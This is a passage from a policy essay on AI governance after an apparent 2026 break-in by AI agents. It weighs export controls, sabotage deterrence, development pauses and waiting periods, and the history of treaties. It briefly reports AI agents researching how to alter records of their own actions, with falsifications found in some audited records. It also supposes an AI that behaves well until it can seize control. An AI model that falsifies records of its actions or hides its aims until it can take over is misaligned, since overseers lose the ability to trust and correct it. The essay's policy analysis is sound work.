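| Response | What came before the break-in | What the break-in may have added |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models, which Lieu also cited | The timing and much of the argument |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight of frontier AI | A draft in June | Pressure for hearings |
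| "Pacing the Frontier" | Anthropic's June research, which said the world lacked tools to pace AI | Probably some signatures |
| Voluntary government testing | An executive order in June | A stronger case for funding the testers |
| US–China AI dialogue | A promise of talks in May | Perhaps the choice of an incident channel |
| White House accord | Trump's existing preference for voluntary rules | Probably the clause on hacking |

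The elections are even harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. But many of those voters may have been worried about electricity bills rather than rogue AI agents.

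The events of 2026 support the claim that governments use what is already there. The FRONTIER Act and the dialogue with China were both under way before the break-in. But more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the break-in hadn't led to any binding international rule, whereas governments adopted the two Chernobyl conventions within five months of the accident. Wilkinson and colleagues could answer that a break-in at a technology company was too small and too one-sided to count as a focusing event. That's reasonable, but the theory becomes difficult to test if every crisis that produces little is later judged to be the wrong kind.

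### Depending on the right kind of crisis

The strategy depends on a crisis severe enough to make governments act but mild enough to survive. Wilkinson and colleagues don't discuss the possibility that nobody recovers from the first major crisis. A series of worsening accidents would provide warnings, but an AI system capable of taking control might behave well until it was confident of success. The July agents were already researching how to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it checked.

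Made-up numbers can illustrate what preparation might be worth. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a serious but recoverable crisis comes first, and a 30 per cent chance that such a crisis makes the main powers willing to negotiate. Suppose also that having a text ready raises the chance of a useful agreement then from 10 to 30 per cent. Preparation adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or three percentage points, to the overall chance of an agreement. That could be well worth the work of a few dozen drafters and diplomats. It would be a poor reason to stop seeking limits before a crisis, and having a draft ready doesn't require anyone to stop.

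Even a recoverable crisis may lead people to look for someone to blame. After the break-in, Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A nonprofit sued to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. Such blame can be useful domestically, where courts and legislators can act on it. It became harder to treat OpenAI as the only offender once Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents.

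Between rival states, blame is more damaging. A loss of control is likely to start in one company in one country, so it won't meet the condition that all major powers suffer equally. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that countries investigate crises together and announce the cause jointly, but in their example, Britain and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyberattack, so allies were uniting against a rival. After an AI accident, American and Chinese investigators would have to agree on what had happened, possibly while each government suspected the other of an attack. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that even within the US Senate, members who discussed the break-in disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

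Attention also moves on. By the start of December, Congress was questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the scandal has increased the sense of urgency about AI. But the scandal mostly strengthens the case for tighter controls on chip sales to China, which could make a deal with Beijing harder.

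Political opportunities can return. Democrats take control of Congress in January and can revive the bills that stalled this year, although Trump can still veto them. International drafts on AI may need to wait much longer, and they will become outdated in the meantime. A text about refrigerant gases could go unused for years and still describe the same gases. The compute thresholds in an AI agreement would not last that long, so somebody has to keep revising them while few politicians are interested.

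## The case for acting without a global agreement

Some people expect that the governments that matter will never want to sign a treaty, which would make a draft useless. They also doubt that there is time to wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

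People who favor acting without a global agreement want to use what one country, a group of allies or a single company already controls. They disagree about whether to hold rivals back, threaten them, set an example for them, or prepare to cope with whatever they build.

### Keeping the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), say the case for racing rests on four assumptions. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls it first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. The third is that a nation's security therefore depends on who gets there first, and the fourth is that some other country is already racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a country should refuse any rule that slows its own developers and do what it can to slow its rivals.

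A more cautious version of the argument is that a lead gives a developer time. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous flaw, while one that is a month ahead probably can't. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, partly for this reason and partly to have more leverage in negotiations. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require the winner to dominate anyone.

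The main tool is export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. But the research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail by only about seven months.

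The Institute attributes most of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Chip controls don't prevent this. ChinaTalk describes one campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges with an American model. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Denying China the inputs to frontier AI therefore requires controlling access to models as well as chips.

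Allies matter because the United States doesn't make everything an AI industry needs. On 15 November 2026, the country signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all members of Pax Silica. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that the supply chain relies on. Working groups will deal with security, supply chains and AI adoption.

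The first ten signatories of the Pax Silica declaration did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, the only source of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026). Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have called the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but he still thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind. The declaration may help governments catch smugglers, but members can keep selling to China if they choose.

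Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing tend to see, in which a country gets the best result of all by racing alone. They argue that this payoff is set much too high, because the winner would also suffer if an AI system escaped its control or a frightened rival started a war to prevent its victory. They also doubt that reaching AGI first would let a country dominate the others.

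This objection is stronger against racing than against export controls. A government can keep chips from a rival and still slow its own companies down, which is roughly what Amodei recommends.

### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

A country that can't stay ahead in AI, or doesn't trust the leader, could threaten to break whatever the leader builds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals disable any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already more or less in this position, since none could safely let another win.

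Their ladder of responses starts quietly:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil its training runs or damage its chips.
3. The state openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. It bombs the data centres.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They want governments to explain this ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also want developers to build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would combine deterrence with efforts to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and with more domestic chip manufacturing.

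MAIM is attractive because it penalises defection in a prisoner's dilemma without requiring a treaty or trust. Each state acts on intelligence it gathers itself, and a giant data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage. Supporters can also argue, as MIRI does for its treaty, that states would attack threatening projects anyway.

But a satellite can photograph a data centre without revealing what it is computing. Suppose that one in 20 large projects is a real bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies recognise 80 per cent of the real bids, and wrongly raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the ordinary projects. The chance that a project they flag is a real bid is then only about 30 per cent:

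(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

These numbers are invented, but because real bids are rare, even agencies that are right most of the time could be wrong about most of the targets they send their governments after.

An attack is also hard to time, because it has to come after the bid is recognisable and before it succeeds. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, that interval may be only a few months, and a state afraid of missing it will want to strike early. Ordinary commercial progress doesn't turn into a bid for dominance at any obvious moment, so MAIM would work better against one enormous government project than against several companies that improve their products every few months. Sabotage also only delays a project if its owner keeps copies of the model elsewhere.

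The most serious worry about MAIM is escalation. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could overlook, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike first, based on an estimate, at a country that may have nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others.

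Covert sabotage has its own danger because other failures can be mistaken for it. If a Chinese training run failed mysteriously, the cause might be American sabotage, a software bug or escaped AI agents. If Washington had announced a policy of covert sabotage, an American official who called Beijing to say the failure was an accident would be much harder to believe.

### Slowing down alone

A leading developer can also restrain itself and hope that others follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the theory on which he founded Anthropic a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they joined because of one of the company's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice.

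Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to slow American developers down, and the law he outlines has five parts:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
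- Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly stronger model to help improve future ones, and an agency can extend the wait.
- The government can block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk.

The wait is meant to slow AI's contribution to its own development and to give people time to study each model before using it in that research.

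Anthropic has already taken some steps on its own. It postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and it has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

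Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The essay accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

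There is little sign yet that rivals are following. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example encourages others to race too.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that all developers would share. Companies would agree not to push "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a certain level until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help but that other limits would be better. A company could cheat, for example, by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would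 predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

### How much time this buys

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day of delay.

The figure is so low because the model assumes the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can still run experiments, find better algorithms and improve existing models, and the postponed run will benefit from what they learn. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The estimate leaves out whatever Anthropic does with the six weeks. If better security prevents a rival from stealing the model, the delay could be well worthwhile even if it hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive.

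The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to one model after another. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence with the same group's forecasting model, so its results are not an independent check on Lifland's.

| Wait before a new model can help with research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
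|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months* | 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days |

*Lifland's figures here are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Making researchers wait before they use each new model can cause a delay longer than the wait, because slower research makes every later model arrive later too. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model whose wait is over, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

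Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. All his estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they depend on AI already contributing a lot to AI research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter pieces of real work than such forecasts imply. If he is right, a waiting period would gain less time, because a company loses little by doing without a weak assistant, but it would also be less urgently needed.

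Gould and Bostock quote Amodei (2026), who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

A country could slow down more than this without falling behind. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers depend so much on American progress that they would slow down too if they had fewer new models to copy. Compute also has diminishing returns. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so American companies that gave up half their compute would lose roughly three months of their lead, which they could accept once and perhaps twice.

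### Would rules be futile, or written by incumbents?

Many people who prefer to act alone think that global rules would be worse than useless, because one determined cheat could defeat them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible and point out that each country influences what its opponent does. If the United States announces that it will race whatever happens, China has little reason to hold back. They conclude that a country serves its own interests better by giving others reasons to cooperate. This answers the claim that racing is inevitable, but it doesn't show that China would accept any particular limit.

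Another objection is regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to do this. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. Freedom Bunker reports a broader complaint about Amodei's November plan from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argued that when rules are aimed at companies with large legal teams, those companies end up writing the rules and shutting everyone else out. He added that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it.

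A company can sincerely fear AI and still profit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Worldwide rules would make this worse, because a newcomer could no longer move to a country with different ones. But some rules favour incumbents much more than others. Mandatory audits have fixed costs, which weigh most on small companies trying to reach the frontier. A waiting period mostly hurts whichever company has the strongest new model, so an incumbent that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to choose one. Fist and colleagues suggest judging every measure partly by whether officials could misuse it to concentrate power in a few companies.

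Refusing global rules doesn't avoid capture either. Export controls protect American developers from Chinese competitors, and Anthropic, one of those developers, lobbies for them.

### Making society harder to damage

Governments could also worry less about who builds powerful AI and more about what damage it can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. They describe resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

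Kapoor and Narayanan gave the reasoning in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the fraud, and they work no matter which model wrote the message. A policy that allows only a few trusted developers to have powerful AI is fragile by comparison, because a single theft can defeat it.

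Resilience can protect people without a treaty. During the WannaCry attack of 2017, hospitals were protected if they had installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Governments can also pay for other defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and backup systems for power grids. Most of this would be useful even if AI progress stopped, which makes resilience the easiest of these strategies to support.

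Resilience works best against attackers who are not much more capable than the defenders. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this leads to superintelligence. If it does, better email filters and backup generators are unlikely to be enough. Resilience also takes years to build. A hospital group that needs three years to replace its old computers gets little protection from a programme that starts shortly before attacks become much more sophisticated.

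### What each strategy leaves to others

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Acting alone covers them unevenly.

| Risk | Keeping the lead | Threatening sabotage | Slowing down alone | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control and takes over | Helps only if the leader spends the time on safety | Could stop a project that rivals spot in time | Helps with the developer's own models | Little help |
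| Someone uses AI to dominate the world | Holds back rivals but not the leader | Could stop a visible project | Little help | Little help |
| A state starts a war to stop a rival's AI | Makes it more likely | Could make it more or less likely | Makes it slightly less likely | Little effect |
| Smaller shocks add up to a collapse | Little help | Little help | Gives institutions some time | Its main purpose |
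| People gradually hand over power to AI | May make it worse | Little help | Gives institutions some time | Some help |
| **What other states must do** | Fail to find substitutes, and not retaliate | Treat an attack as limited | Slow down too, or stay behind | Contain disasters that start on their territory |

The strategies can also conflict. Tight chip controls give a cautious leader more room to slow down, but they also give China reason to distrust any offer to negotiate. When journalists asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA.

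Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, before any agreement, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If a few extra months were enough, the United States could delay that long and still be ahead, but Lifland thinks it will take many years, and the American lead is less than a year.

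## Do international agreements change behaviour, and do small ones grow?

Lifland's pause, if it worked, would lead to an agreement that the United States and China both had to keep. Gradualists also rely on governments keeping their agreements, and they expect today's modest agreements to become demanding ones. The history of past agreements matters as much as the specifics of AI in judging whether governments keep their promises and whether small promises lead to larger ones.

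### The largest review of what treaties do

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties. They found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail to pool. Those 82 studies supplied 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so to combine the results, the team converted each one into a Z-statistic, which shows how far a result is from zero compared with its margin of error. But a small effect can produce a large Z-statistic if it is measured precisely, so the pooled results don't show how much good a successful treaty does.

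Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties in each group and how many allowed members to punish violations.

| Policy field | Treaties | With enforcement | Measurable progress towards the treaty's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 in total | 0 | No, in any of the four |

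The exception for trade and finance extended to some social outcomes. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had two of the largest social benefits in the review: less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. Another possibility is that joining a treaty brings more scrutiny, so recorded abuse can rise even when actual abuse does not.

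Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. Since none of the 28 treaties in the bottom row had enforcement, the finding seems to rest on two environmental treaties, which may have done better for other reasons. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement. Trade treaties can probably work without enforcement provisions because a country can punish a broken promise by raising its own tariffs. However, *Big Treaties, Small Effects* found that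 a group of tariff treaties did not raise total trade.

Treaties negotiated in smaller groups, which Poirier puts at fewer than about five countries, also seemed to do better. This supports starting an AI agreement with the United States and China. Effects looked larger when researchers measured them at signature than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change what governments do. An explanation less favourable to treaties is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

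The review cannot settle the case for arms control. Its group of 28 treaties that includes security also covers three other fields, so at most 25 are security treaties, and probably far fewer, since news coverage of the review names many human rights treaties. The review also excludes treaties between only two countries, such as the American–Soviet and American–Russian agreements SALT and New START. Its published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, focused on health and did not list security among its example fields.

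This method is also hard to apply to this subject. Economists can compare trade among many countries every year, but nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many of the treaties without measurable effects may lack good studies.

### Promises that are easy to keep

Governments mostly do what their treaties require, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that most treaties have little effect. The lawyers Chayes and Chayes, in *On compliance*, and others in the "managerial" school saw this good record as evidence that treaties work without much punishment. In their view, governments usually break rules because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or staff to comply, or social and economic conditions have changed. Their proposed remedies are clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

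They also had practical objections to sanctions. Usually only major powers can impose them, and they work best against weak countries. A government that retaliates can provoke further retaliation and lose a partner it will need later. Transparency deters cheating with fewer drawbacks, because a government that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but denied that it proved much. Governments choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore only show that they promised what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. This doesn't show that rehearsals are useless,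 because the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

They call the missing measure "depth of cooperation", meaning how much a treaty requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. Both sides could comply with the SALT agreements without giving up much. The 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

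Deeper promises are more tempting to break. In one example, Downs and colleagues imagine two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If one cheats on a deal to lower them, the other retaliates for a set number of rounds. Two rounds are enough to deter cheating on a deal that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it if the cut is more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the deal. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the example shows why a good record with small promises is weak evidence of how governments would treat large ones.

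An AI agreement could have the same flaw. If the United States and China promised never to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons by itself, they might comply because neither had planned to do it. The promise could still be useful as reassurance, but compliance would not show that either country would stop a profitable training run.

Managerialists can answer that governments face prisoner's dilemmas less often than Downs and colleagues assume, and more often face assurance games, where information is mostly enough for cooperation. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument loses its force if prisoner's dilemmas are rare. The best cases for managerialists are the arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s, including START, which cut strategic missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and their warheads by about 40 per cent without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that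 the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the Soviet Union's earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty.

They put more weight on trade, where rules became stricter over several decades. Under GATT, an accused country could veto the verdict against it, and members used formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made approval for retaliation nearly automatic. European governments similarly gave their common court more power as they integrated their economies. This is a correlation in two cases, but it fits the theory, and the managerial school has no obvious explanation for why governments would strengthen enforcement. Enforcement can also weaken. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body since 2017. Since December 2019 the body has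 had too few judges to hear cases, so a country that loses can stall the verdict by appealing.

Downs later observed in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that growing cooperation on security and human rights had led many scholars to question the value of enforcement. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties had no measurable effect in either field. If most treaties are shallow, one would expect high compliance and small effects.

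### How the ozone agreement grew

People who think modest agreements can grow into stronger ones usually cite the protection of the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework convention, governments promised to cooperate on research but postponed restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the layer. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

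In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their own deadline up to 1996.

The agreement's terms helped this happen. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or buy products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them, so staying out became more expensive with every country that joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to make the cuts and, from 1991, a fund that has paid out billions of dollars to convert their factories. A two-thirds vote, with majorities among both rich and developing countries, could speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list, and the changes then bound every member without new ratification.

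The industry was also unusually easy to persuade. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the replacements. Consumers could keep their refrigerators, so politicians had little reason to fear a public backlash.

The Montreal Protocol has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. UN scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

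Downs and colleagues were sceptical even of this success. They cite research which found that the protocol's cuts were ones that polluters were already prepared to make, and they point out that most of the early reductions came before ratification. This objection is fair for the 1987 text but less convincing for the later stages, when China and other developing countries with rising CFC use gave up the chemicals with outside money. In a simulation by NASA scientists, CFC use grew by 3 per cent a year and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065, but that result depends on the assumed growth, which sceptics dispute.

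The agreement also survived serious cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. No country imposed sanctions, so managerialists could cite the case as support for their view. The agreement held because instruments abroad could measure the gas and Beijing had little reason to protect a few factories making cheap insulation foam.

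### The climate agreements

The climate convention of 1992 copied the Vienna model. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–12. It set no binding targets for China or India. The United States signed but never ratified it, partly because senators would not accept limits that did not apply to developing countries.

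Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 per cent added. But it could avoid this penalty by leaving or by refusing a target for the next period. Canada withdrew when it was far from meeting its target. The countries that stayed in complied, some by buying credits from others. Formerly communist countries met their targets easily because their industries had collapsed before anyone signed. World carbon dioxide emissions rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012, so compliance alone is a poor measure of Kyoto's success.

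Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target and updates it every five years. Nearly every country joined, because joining committed them to very little. Many then set targets too weak to meet the agreement's goals. The UN Environment Programme said in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from forecasts of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for some of this improvement, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the agreement, which may have encouraged investment in them. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021, and left again in January 2026.

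Regular meetings do not guarantee progress. Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater use the term "institutional paralysis" for environmental treaties that produce many decisions but little practical change, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. UN talks on plastic pollution collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text. Even when treaties require countries to report their progress, treaty secretariats seldom have enough technical staff to check the reports, according to *Strengthening the Global Environmental Treaty System* in Issues in Science and Technology.

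The ozone and climate agreements both began with framework conventions, so that format does not explain their different results. CFCs were a small part of the economy and had substitutes, while fossil fuels powered most of the economy. Staying out of Montreal also put countries at a disadvantage, whereas a country outside Kyoto could burn coal and still gain from other countries' restraint.

### Limits on weapons

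The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The treaty solved a public health problem by reducing radioactive fallout, although France and China stayed out and kept testing above ground for years. But it did little to slow the arms race. The superpowers moved their programmes underground, and both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

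A complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate. Governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996, but it is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several have refused. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations have operated anyway and detected all six of North Korea's tests. A norm against testing also grew without the treaty in force, and for a quarter of a century after 1998 North Korea was the only country to test openly. Computer simulations helped by giving the nuclear powers a partial substitute.

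Agreements on the weapons themselves became stricter for a while. The modest SALT limits of 1972 eventually led to START in 1991 and New START in 2010, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year in each country. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over 50 years, so rivals have repeatedly accepted some verification. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, although much of that fall was due to the end of the Cold War.

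Then the progress reversed. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls, notes that two-country deals such as START can avoid the gridlock of large forums but may break down after a geopolitical shock. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness, and Taiwan is the obvious source of such a shock.

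The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying precedent, because a superpower cheated on it from the start. The convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, so the treaty required little change from it. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, joined it, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia did not admit the truth about Sverdlovsk until 1992.

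Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later agreed to exchange annual declarations, which many never submit. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets. The convention has strengthened the taboo against these weapons, though most members probably never wanted them. After half a century it still has no inspectors, so it is a poor precedent for signing a ban first and adding checks later. Governments did better with chemical weapons. In 1925 they had banned only the use of these weapons, but in 1993 they agreed to abolish them, with inspectors from the beginning. By 2023 every country that had declared a stockpile had destroyed it, although Syria had hidden part of its programme.

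Enforcing a treaty also requires governments to respond to the violations they detect. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. American officials missed most Japanese violations, but Downs and colleagues cite research showing that domestic politics also kept them from responding effectively to the ones they knew about. The need for a response helps explain why Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from transparency in treaties without penalties. Other governments may have no reason to act on a human rights report, whereas a satellite photograph of new missiles gives a rival a reason to build its own.

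### Thirteen years to begin drafting

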